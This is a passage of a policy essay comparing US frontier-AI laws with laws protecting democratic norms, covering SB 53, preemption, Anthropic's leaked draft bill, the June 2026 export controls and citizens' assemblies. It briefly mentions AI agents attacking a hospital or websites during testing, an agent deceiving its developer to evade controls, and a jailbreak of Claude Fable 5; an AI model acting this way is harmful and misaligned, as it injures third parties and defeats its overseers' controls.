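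But the claim is too simple, because states have also passed laws on how AI is used. In 2024 Newsom rejected the frontier bill but signed the bills on uses. New York enacted rules on chatbots and synthetic media in the same year as the RAISE Act, MultiState notes. Even Colorado's replacement law regulates uses, and it passed the state House 57 to 6, according to Capitol Releases.

Laws requiring disclosure seem to pass more easily than laws that hold companies responsible for preventing harm. California replaced the liability in SB 1047 with a requirement that companies publish safety frameworks. Colorado replaced its duty of care with required notices and explanations, and New York dropped audits from its frontier law. Each state kept its aim but reduced the burden on companies.

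The Illinois audits are an exception. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that California is about to start designating independent organisations to verify AI risks, so frontier law may be getting stricter. SB 243 goes beyond disclosure too, which suggests that legislators will impose stronger duties when a law is narrow and protects children. These are prominent examples, and counting every state bill would be a better test.

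The number of opponents probably also matters. A law on hiring or benefits affects thousands of employers, banks and insurers, each with a reason to complain to its local legislator, while a frontier law affects only a handful of developers. But three of those developers opposed SB 1047 and the governor vetoed it, so a bill with few opponents can still fail if they are powerful.

### Three incidents under three kinds of law

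The difference between these laws is easiest to see in particular cases. Suppose that:

- Two days before an election, someone anonymously posts a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe.
- Benefits software wrongly marks applicants with foreign names as ineligible, and 400 families lose food aid.
- During a test at a frontier laboratory, an AI agent breaks into a hospital and disables its records for a day. Two patients suffer serious injuries because of delayed treatment, and repairs cost $30 million.

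| Incident | SB 53 | Colorado-type law | General law | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake video | No specific duty | No duty, because nobody used software to decide about a person | The candidate can sue the maker for defamation | A remedy before the vote, especially if nobody can identify the maker |
| Biased benefits system | No specific duty | Notice, reasons, correction of data and human review, enforced by the attorney general | Families can appeal, and can sue over unfair procedure or discrimination | A duty to test the software for bias beforehand |
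| Agent attacks hospital | The developer must report the incident and follow its own framework, enforced by the attorney general | No duty | Prosecutors can bring charges for computer crime, and the hospital and patients can sue for negligence | Approval of risky tests in advance, and certain compensation for victims |

SB 53 and a Colorado-type law have almost no overlap in these cases. SB 53 would do nothing for the 400 families, the Colorado law would do nothing about the hospital, and neither would address the video. California's 2024 laws on election deepfakes targeted that problem, but judges have since struck some of them down.

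General law covers all three incidents to some extent, which supports the view that existing law can address much of the problem. But it takes effect late, and it often requires proof that victims will struggle to find. An American politician who sues for defamation must show that the maker knew the video was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Individuals who sue under federal civil rights law over a publicly funded programme must generally prove intentional discrimination, which is difficult when the discrimination came from patterns in old data. Computer crime laws usually require intent too, and the laboratory did not mean to attack a hospital.

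The hospital case also shows that the duty to report depends heavily on injuries. SB 53 requires a report when loss of control over a frontier model causes death or bodily injury. A developer whose agent copied the hospital's records without hurting anyone would probably have to report it only if the agent had deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries, so a developer could argue that it didn't have to report a similar attack. The stricter 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois wouldn't change this, because those states define a serious incident in much the same way.

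### How preemption forces a choice

A state can pass a law on frontier models one year and a law on how AI is used the next, and neither displaces the other. But if Congress offers a single federal law in exchange for preempting existing state laws, legislators have to decide which state protections they would give up.

In 2025, in the first major attempt to override state AI laws, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them, including both laws that protect societal norms and institutions and laws that constrain frontier models. The House set no federal safety standard to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review. An executive order can direct federal lawyers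 to challenge state laws in court, but it can't repeal those laws.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, offered more in return for displacing state laws. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the bill would require independent evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk under federal standards. It would displace state frontier laws, including all three in the table, but keep child safety laws and some other state laws in place. Trahan's later rewrite would also keep stricter state laws in place.

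This original exchange was mostly like for like, since Congress would replace state frontier laws with a federal one. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that he could accept a different trade, in which Congress preempts state rules on content labels, deepfakes and child safety but not frontier laws. Someone who wanted to protect institutions first would probably reject that trade, because labels on fake videos are among the few AI rules that directly protect elections. The two groups could agree on every new federal safeguard and still disagree about which state laws to give up.

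### Promises without a statute

The White House Accord of September 2026 avoided this conflict by not changing any law. Trump and six technology companies agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It doesn't displace any state law, though companies could cite it as a reason for Congress to wait.

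The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar complaint about the year's agreements with AI companies, which include a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It says the agreements don't make clear which agency judges whether companies keep their commitments, and set no threshold for failure. Cato mainly worries that a president could use this vagueness to punish a company he disliked. The vagueness would also help a company that broke its promises, because nobody could be certain that it had.

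### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. The draft would require developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and admit independent evaluators, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. It would displace most of the state rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

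Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. No other federal agency could halt the model on its own. California's SB 53 uses the same thresholds to determine which risks a developer must plan for, but it is much harder to prove an imminent catastrophe than to plan for a possible one.

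Hashim also reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that developers could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would cause its developer, its users and the public. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, points out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He thinks the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model, partly because it would stop state courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk.

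Bullock also partly defended the draft, calling it a "pretty reasonable AI safety bill" in comments quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thought it better than the FRONTIER Act on evaluators' access to information but weaker on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He added that even someone who took safety seriously might want to limit those powers if they distrusted the president. This is a fair reason to involve a judge, but it doesn't explain why the judge should hear only about the downsides of blocking a model, or why the draft would prevent the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators.

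Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that preemption should be narrow and come only with a very strong federal standard. His statement appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino noted that the draft spared state laws on children, whistleblowers and liability. He promised clearer wording to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also said some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation.

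Six weeks after the leak, Amodei set out his five principles in an essay and wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. That is hard to reconcile with the October draft, which would have set a ceiling on the main duties in state frontier laws. A revised draft would show whether Anthropic has changed its mind or sees the October draft as a compromise and the essay as its ideal.

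### What the new Congress could pass

Even if every Democrat in the new Congress supports a bill, they will need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, since several Republican senators already want action. He is much less hopeful about overriding a veto. He expects the most support for measures popular in both parties, such as protecting model weights from theft and tightening export controls on chips. Whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports and shutdown mechanisms might also attract large majorities. Wiblin campaigns for stricter rules and may be optimistic, but these measures resemble ones that states have already passed or that companies say they support.

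Kornbluh describes a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require the largest developers to keep a working off switch. Another bill, from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use. It would also make developers liable for foreseeable injuries and let states go further. Senator Mark Kelly wants federal experts to define hazard levels for AI within six months, with safeguards for each level, much as governments do for laboratories that handle pathogens.

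All of these would mainly constrain frontier developers. That is partly because Kornbluh was writing about dangerous models, and Democrats have other proposals on workers and civil rights. But none of the measures that Wiblin thinks could win large bipartisan majorities would give a benefit claimant a right to an explanation or protect a candidate from a fake video. If he is right about the votes, Congress would act first on frontier models even if most Democrats did not consider that aim more important.

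Presidents are less likely to veto must-pass legislation, because doing so could shut down the government or leave the armed forces without a budget. Wiblin would use such legislation to fund the government's AI testing centre. By Kornbluh's figures, the centre has a yearly budget of roughly $10 million, while drug oversight at the FDA costs $2.1 billion. Funding is also easier to negotiate than preemption, since neither side has to give up a state law. More money would help the centre test frontier models, but it would help benefit claimants only if Congress also told the centre to examine the software that agencies use.

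Congress could still preempt the states' laws. Mowshowitz fears that supporters of preemption will try to pass it before January, when Republicans lose control and the laws in New York, Illinois and Colorado take effect. After that, Republicans could demand preemption in exchange for their votes for a frontier bill. The wording of the preemption clause would then determine whether Colorado's right to an explanation and California's rules on companion chatbots survived.

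States may also want stricter laws than they have now. Experts commissioned by Newsom have proposed that laboratories prove they can shut down their models, that state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest laboratories, and that California be able to order a dangerous model shut down. The first proposal resembles a requirement in the bill he vetoed in 2024. Wiblin wants California to act immediately as a stopgap, but that would be pointless if Congress then overrode the new law.

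Congress can also investigate without the president's signature. Wiblin wants committees to question AI companies under oath about their training runs, unpublished safety tests and the attacks by their AI agents. The same committees could ask agencies how often their software wrongly denies benefits and how many people win their appeals. Each committee's new chair will have to decide which hearing to hold first.

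## Who gains power under each kind of rule

Any AI law that works gives somebody the power to stop a company, an agency or a speaker from doing something. Critics of frontier rules fear that this power will go to the largest AI companies, or to a president who wants to punish one of them. Critics of rules that protect norms fear giving it to whoever decides which norms count. Each group can point to real cases to support its warning that the other's law would endanger democracy.

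### Could frontier rules protect the largest companies?

*Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, illustrates regulatory capture with medicines. If the companies that invent drugs could design the approval process for cheap copies, they could make it so expensive that no copies reached the market. The article makes a similar accusation about the safety tests Amodei proposes. But a company can benefit from a rule and still be right about it, so supporting the accusation requires explaining how the rule would shift power.

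*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to the proposal for frontier regulation by Anderljung and colleagues. Howard argues that because people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, a developer can prevent misuse only by keeping the full model to itself and selling a restricted service. The developer's staff can still study and modify the full model, and use it to build better ones. Anyone who wants power then has a reason to steal the model, or to get a job at the company or its regulator. If developers also need a licence, Howard argues, the licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world.

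Howard's worry about unequal access now looks justified, since companies do keep their most capable models in-house, and exclusive access is one route to an AI-enabled coup. But no licensing law caused this. Frontier models cost too much for most organisations to build, and Howard mentions other advantages large companies have, such as Google's hoard of data. He also claimed that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. That claim is hard to defend after this year's attacks during testing.

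Compliance costs are a simpler danger for small companies. Suppose that tests, audits and reports cost $10 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, and 20% for a company with $50 million. If the duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, as most of those in California's SB 53 do, no company that has to comply would spend more than 2%. A size threshold therefore deals with most of this problem. It would help less if the law required a licence, because a new competitor that grew past the threshold might have to stop and wait for permission, but none of the three state frontier laws requires a licence.

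Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal for a $1 billion spending trigger, worried that other groups could capture the regulator. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, written while SB 1047 was pending, he imagined a new agency that looks for catastrophic risks and finds few. Parents start teaching their children at home with AI, and public schools lay off staff. Teachers' unions ask politicians to act, and the politicians turn to the agency because it knows about frontier models. The agency finds fault with the developers' safety paperwork and takes them to court, and the legislature rewards it with more staff and wider powers.

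Ball's story is hypothetical, and some of the questions the unions ask in it are reasonable, such as whether the software is biased. But he identified a real weakness in the bill, which at the time would have let the agency change the computing threshold for modified versions of large models whenever it liked. A reader replied that without a modest regulator, legislators would respond to the first AI scandal with a broader and worse law. That is also plausible. Both could accept an agency whose powers only the legislature can extend.

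A size threshold can't stop one large company from shaping the rules to suit itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) complained that the "sensible and targeted" regulations Anthropic requests all give Anthropic an advantage. He also rejected Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank supervisors, whom banks obey because the government can punish them. To Karpf, METR's work at Anthropic looks more like that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

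Comparing METR to Andersen is fairer about power than about money. Anthropic can redact METR's reports or end the arrangement, and METR can't fine anyone, but METR takes no payment for its assessments, whereas Enron paid Andersen large fees. Karpf would rather make companies liable when their products attack websites, and strictly enforce that liability. This is compatible with giving evaluators a legal right of access, since they could provide the evidence a court would need of what went wrong inside the company.

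### The export controls of June 2026

The fear of government coercion has a recent example. On 12 June, a Commerce Department letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable was the public version, and Mythos was the same model with some safeguards removed, for selected customers. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

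The government was worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found the jailbreak. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that it could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. But Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no details of the security concern, that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

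An independent evaluator could have tested much of this by giving the same code to the jailbroken Fable and to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then comparing the flaws they found. If the results had been similar, banning only Anthropic's models would have made little sense, but if Fable had found far more flaws, the government would have had a good reason to act quickly.

The legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had often done this for chip sales to China, but never so broadly. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter applied to all foreigners but cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

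It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. A user receives answers but never sees the model's weights, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Rozenshtein finds the legal theory at least plausible, because some answers could be controlled information, such as answers that help someone attack a computer network. But he adds that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which it had little reason to do if the law already covered it.

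The controls lasted 18 days. The department lifted them on 30 June, a week after a company called Legion Legaltech challenged them in court. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. The department may therefore have secured a lasting promise by using authority it lacked. Also in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after the White House merely asked it to.

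### Was it coercion?

There is some evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had already declared the company a supply chain risk after a contract dispute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But officials also pressured OpenAI, and they lifted the ban after talks about safeguards. A real security concern and a grudge could both have contributed, and the secrecy makes it hard to tell how much each mattered.

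The threat later became more general. In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, said export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026). He said Anthropic had come under the controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw a model.

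The Cato Institute objects that the government can do this without meeting any set criteria, publishing its reasons or offering an appeal. A president could call a model dangerous when his real complaint is that it is "too woke" or spreads misinformation. Legion Legaltech did sue, so Cato slightly overstates the problem when it says a company can't ask a court to examine reasons it has never seen. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the law under which American courts normally review agencies. A challenger therefore has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and a company that is losing customers every day may prefer to settle.

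Congress had passed no frontier law when this happened, so the episode is evidence against vague powers, not against frontier legislation. Just Security suggests that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have had no option except to issue private orders to single companies. A statute could provide a better option. Only days earlier, Amodei had asked for a power to block unsafe models, along with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic repeated in its statement that such a power should follow a clear and fair legal process.

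For example, Congress could let an agency suspend a model immediately if it failed a published test that applied to every company, but require the agency to take its evidence to a judge within seven days. The judge could examine secret evidence in private. Under this rule, the hearing in June would have taken place by the 19th, before the government had relaxed any restrictions. In an emergency, this would be faster than Anthropic's leaked draft bill, under which the government would need a judge's approval first. The law would also have to forbid officials from using export controls for the same purpose, because otherwise a president could bypass the procedure by sending another letter.

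Officials have since promised more clarity. Michael said on 4 November that the task force would soon set out all the laws that apply to AI companies (Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). A month later the Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies' compliance programmes, including their controls on AI agents (EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026)). Both would help companies understand their duties without limiting when the government may withdraw a model.

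MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the task force, wants outside auditors to report to company boards and wants the government to be able to check the auditors' work. This would answer part of Karpf's complaint, because the state could punish a company that failed an audit. But an evaluator that the president can dismiss at will may be pressured to find a danger in one company's model and overlook the same danger in another's.

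### Who decides which norms count?

China has the clearest example of a law that protects norms by controlling opinions. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Their output may not damage the country's image, undermine national unity or encourage people to overthrow the socialist system. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under a 2024 technical document that implements these rules, companies should write at least 500 test questions that their model ought to refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95% of them.

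The same measures prohibit discrimination and protect personal data, which many institutions-first advocates also want. A list of protected norms can thus combine rights that most democracies recognise with protection for a ruling party. Chinese courts are not independent of the ruling party, so a developer has little chance of getting that protection removed.

The United States has a much milder version. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that lets agencies buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to avoid, and includes under it the ideas of systemic racism and unconscious bias. It doesn't ban any model, and a government may reasonably care what its own software tells people. But a company that sells one model to everybody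 might change it for all its users to keep a federal contract.

The order also makes an exception that lets a developer build in a partisan judgement if the user asks for it or can easily find out about it. This exception relies on disclosure and doesn't require an official to decide what is true. According to Cato, the Federal Trade Commission intends to act against AI companies if it considers ideological bias a form of deception. That would extend the government's judgement to products that ordinary people use.

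In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down two laws that California had passed in 2024 to protect elections. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris, challenged them, and companies including X joined the litigation. One law required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Mendez ruled that it conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The other let people sue over deceptive fakes of candidates in the months before a vote, and he ruled that it violated the constitutional right to free speech.

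Mendez had explained the problem with the second law in an earlier ruling. Legislators wanted to stop fraud, but the law they wrote also let people sue comedians. It covered fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning, which describes much ordinary political satire. Parody was legal only with a label, and the law required such large text that the label on Kohls's video would have filled the screen.

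These cases support the charge that rules about norms can become rules about speech, but they also show that much depends on whether courts will block such rules. Kohls obtained a temporary ruling within weeks, while a Chinese developer can't expect a judge to strike down the duty to uphold socialist values.

### Procedures and opinions

Institutions-first advocates can reply that a law can protect the procedures through which people disagree without protecting what they believe. These procedures include voting, appeals and *due process*, the right to fair treatment before the state takes something away. One useful test of a rule is what an official would have to decide to apply it.

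| Rule | What the official has to decide |
|---|---|
| Nobody may knowingly tell voters the wrong election date | Whether the date was wrong and the speaker knew it |
| An agency may not stop a benefit until a person has checked the claim | Whether someone checked |
| A chatbot may not damage the country's image | What the country's image should be |
| A model sold to the government may not favour ideological dogma | Which ideas are dogma |

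An official can apply the first two rules without taking a side in politics. American law recognises something like this distinction. In 2018 the Supreme Court wrote that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the fake Biden call in New Hampshire $6 million for disguising the caller's number, and it didn't need to decide whether anything in the call was a legitimate opinion.

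Fake videos of candidates are harder to classify. A video that invents a bribe makes a false factual claim, but one that shows a candidate riding a dinosaur is a joke. A defamation suit would come too late to help before a vote, so legislators could require an expedited hearing for realistic fakes that a speaker presents as genuine. Someone would still have to judge what a reasonable viewer would believe.

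Procedures also involve value judgments. When a legislature decides how many honest claimants an agency may wrongly accuse, it is choosing between saving money and protecting people. The distinction leaves that choice with elected legislators, in a form that voters can see and change. The distinction also applies to discrimination. An inspector doesn't need an opinion about systemic racism to send a hiring program 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often the results differ.

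The distinction would leave some harms without a remedy. If a popular assistant slightly favoured one candidate, a law that avoided regulating opinions couldn't order the company to change the assistant's answers. It could make the company publish the assistant's answers to standard questions about each candidate and let voters judge them. Even then, people would argue about the questions, and accurate answers would look biased if one candidate lied more often than the other.

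### Letting citizens set the pace

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, wants to take some of these decisions away from both companies and governments. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), which she wrote with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, proposes a global *citizens' assembly* independent of AI companies and national governments. Such assemblies usually choose members by lottery so that the group resembles the population, give them time to question experts, and ask them for recommendations.

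Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a *stag hunt*, a problem from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but would do so only if he expected the others to leave. Landemore and Tang argue that companies and countries would likewise prefer to slow down together, but none will if it expects its rivals to keep racing.

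Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, racing is worth 4 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 10*p* on average, which beats racing when *p* is above 40%. Evidence that the rival is keeping its promise could be enough to make both slow down. But suppose that racing while the rival slows down is worth 12, because the winner gains a decisive lead. Each company then does better by racing even if it is certain that the other will slow down, so only a penalty would change its choice, not more evidence about the rival.

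Nobody knows which version is closer to reality. Landemore and Tang believe the first is, because a temporary lead is worth little if the race ruins everyone. Some American officials sound as if they fear slowing down alone, which also fits the first version. Kupor, for instance, warned that adversaries would continue if America slowed down. But a government that expects AI to give it lasting military dominance would believe the second version.

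Landemore and Tang want to reassure rivals through verification and a witness that all sides trust. Evaluators engaged by the companies and applying the companies' own risk thresholds can't give a rival government that assurance. An assembly might be more credible because it would have no stake in who wins, but it would still depend on technical evaluators for evidence.

Speed is the first difficulty. Ireland's citizens' assembly began discussing abortion in November 2016, and the referendum followed 18 months later, in May 2018, which is several times longer than Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Landemore's August essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, suggests working in three stages. AI chatbots would first consult hundreds of millions of people and produce draft principles within months. Groups would then debate them online. Local and national assemblies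 would follow if time allowed, and a global assembly could change or replace the earlier results.

The first stage would be quick because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly a billion users. But the companies that the assembly is supposed to watch would control the questions and summaries. Landemore admits that chatbot users don't represent humanity, and she cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found AI models often have more extreme values than people in any country surveyed. Using several competing models, as she suggests, would make a distorted summary easier to notice, but not if the models shared a bias or their owners had a common interest in avoiding a question.

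Lack of expertise is a smaller problem, provided the assembly gets suitable questions. Its members couldn't determine whether a model can break into a power grid, but they could say how much risk to accept in return for faster medical research. Some evidence suggests that public input can be useful. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, trained a model on principles gathered from about 1,000 Americans. Landemore reports that its answers were less biased in some areas than those of a model trained on Anthropic's own principles.

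The hardest problem is giving the assembly authority. Landemore compares its principles to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained influence over decades, and that may be too slow for frontier policy. She suggests that countries that refuse to take part could lose access to joint research or chips, but governments would have to impose those penalties. France's climate convention is a warning, because the government dropped or weakened many of its 150 members' proposals after President Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered.

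If a global lottery chose 1,000 members in proportion to population, about 170 would come from China and 42 from the United States. Many Americans would not accept limits set by such a body, and its Chinese members might not be able to criticise their government safely.

An assembly could do well at the more modest job suggested in *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*: setting limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and reviewing afterwards whether they acted legitimately. A national assembly could have decided in 2025 what evidence should justify suspending a model. Officials would then have acted within hours in June, and the assembly could have examined their reasons in July. The assembly's limits would not bind anyone until a legislature wrote them into law, and courts would still have to protect minorities from norms that a majority of members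 preferred.

### What both kinds of law need

The June export controls and the rules on AI output have similar weaknesses, and most of the remedies are the same.

| Safeguard | In a frontier law | In a law that protects norms |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Name the test results that justify stopping a model, for every company | Name the act or false statement, whoever benefits from it |
| Written reasons | Tell the company what its model did, and show a judge any secret evidence | Tell the speaker or claimant which rule applied and why |
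| Quick appeal to a court | Hear the case within days, while customers are without the model | Hear the case before the election or before the payment stops |
| Independent evidence | Have public evaluators repeat the test on rival models | Have outside researchers check error rates and political patterns in enforcement |
| Limits on new powers | Require a vote of the legislature before the agency can cover more models or risks | Require one before the agency can cover more kinds of speech or decisions |

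Each kind of law also needs its own safeguard. A frontier law needs a size threshold so that small competitors don't have to meet requirements meant for the largest companies, with some exception for a small company that builds something exceptionally dangerous. A law that protects norms needs to be tested for whether it protects procedures or opinions, because a clear, published rule can still be censorship. China's measures, for example, are fairly explicit about what they prohibit.

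These safeguards have drawbacks. Publishing the tests helps developers prepare for them, and a judge may wrongly lift the suspension of a dangerous model. Frontier-first advocates could reasonably accept these risks, because a power that courts trust is more likely to survive a change of government. They also have a direct interest in independent courts, since a president who can ignore judges can order the release of a dangerous model as well as ban a safe one.
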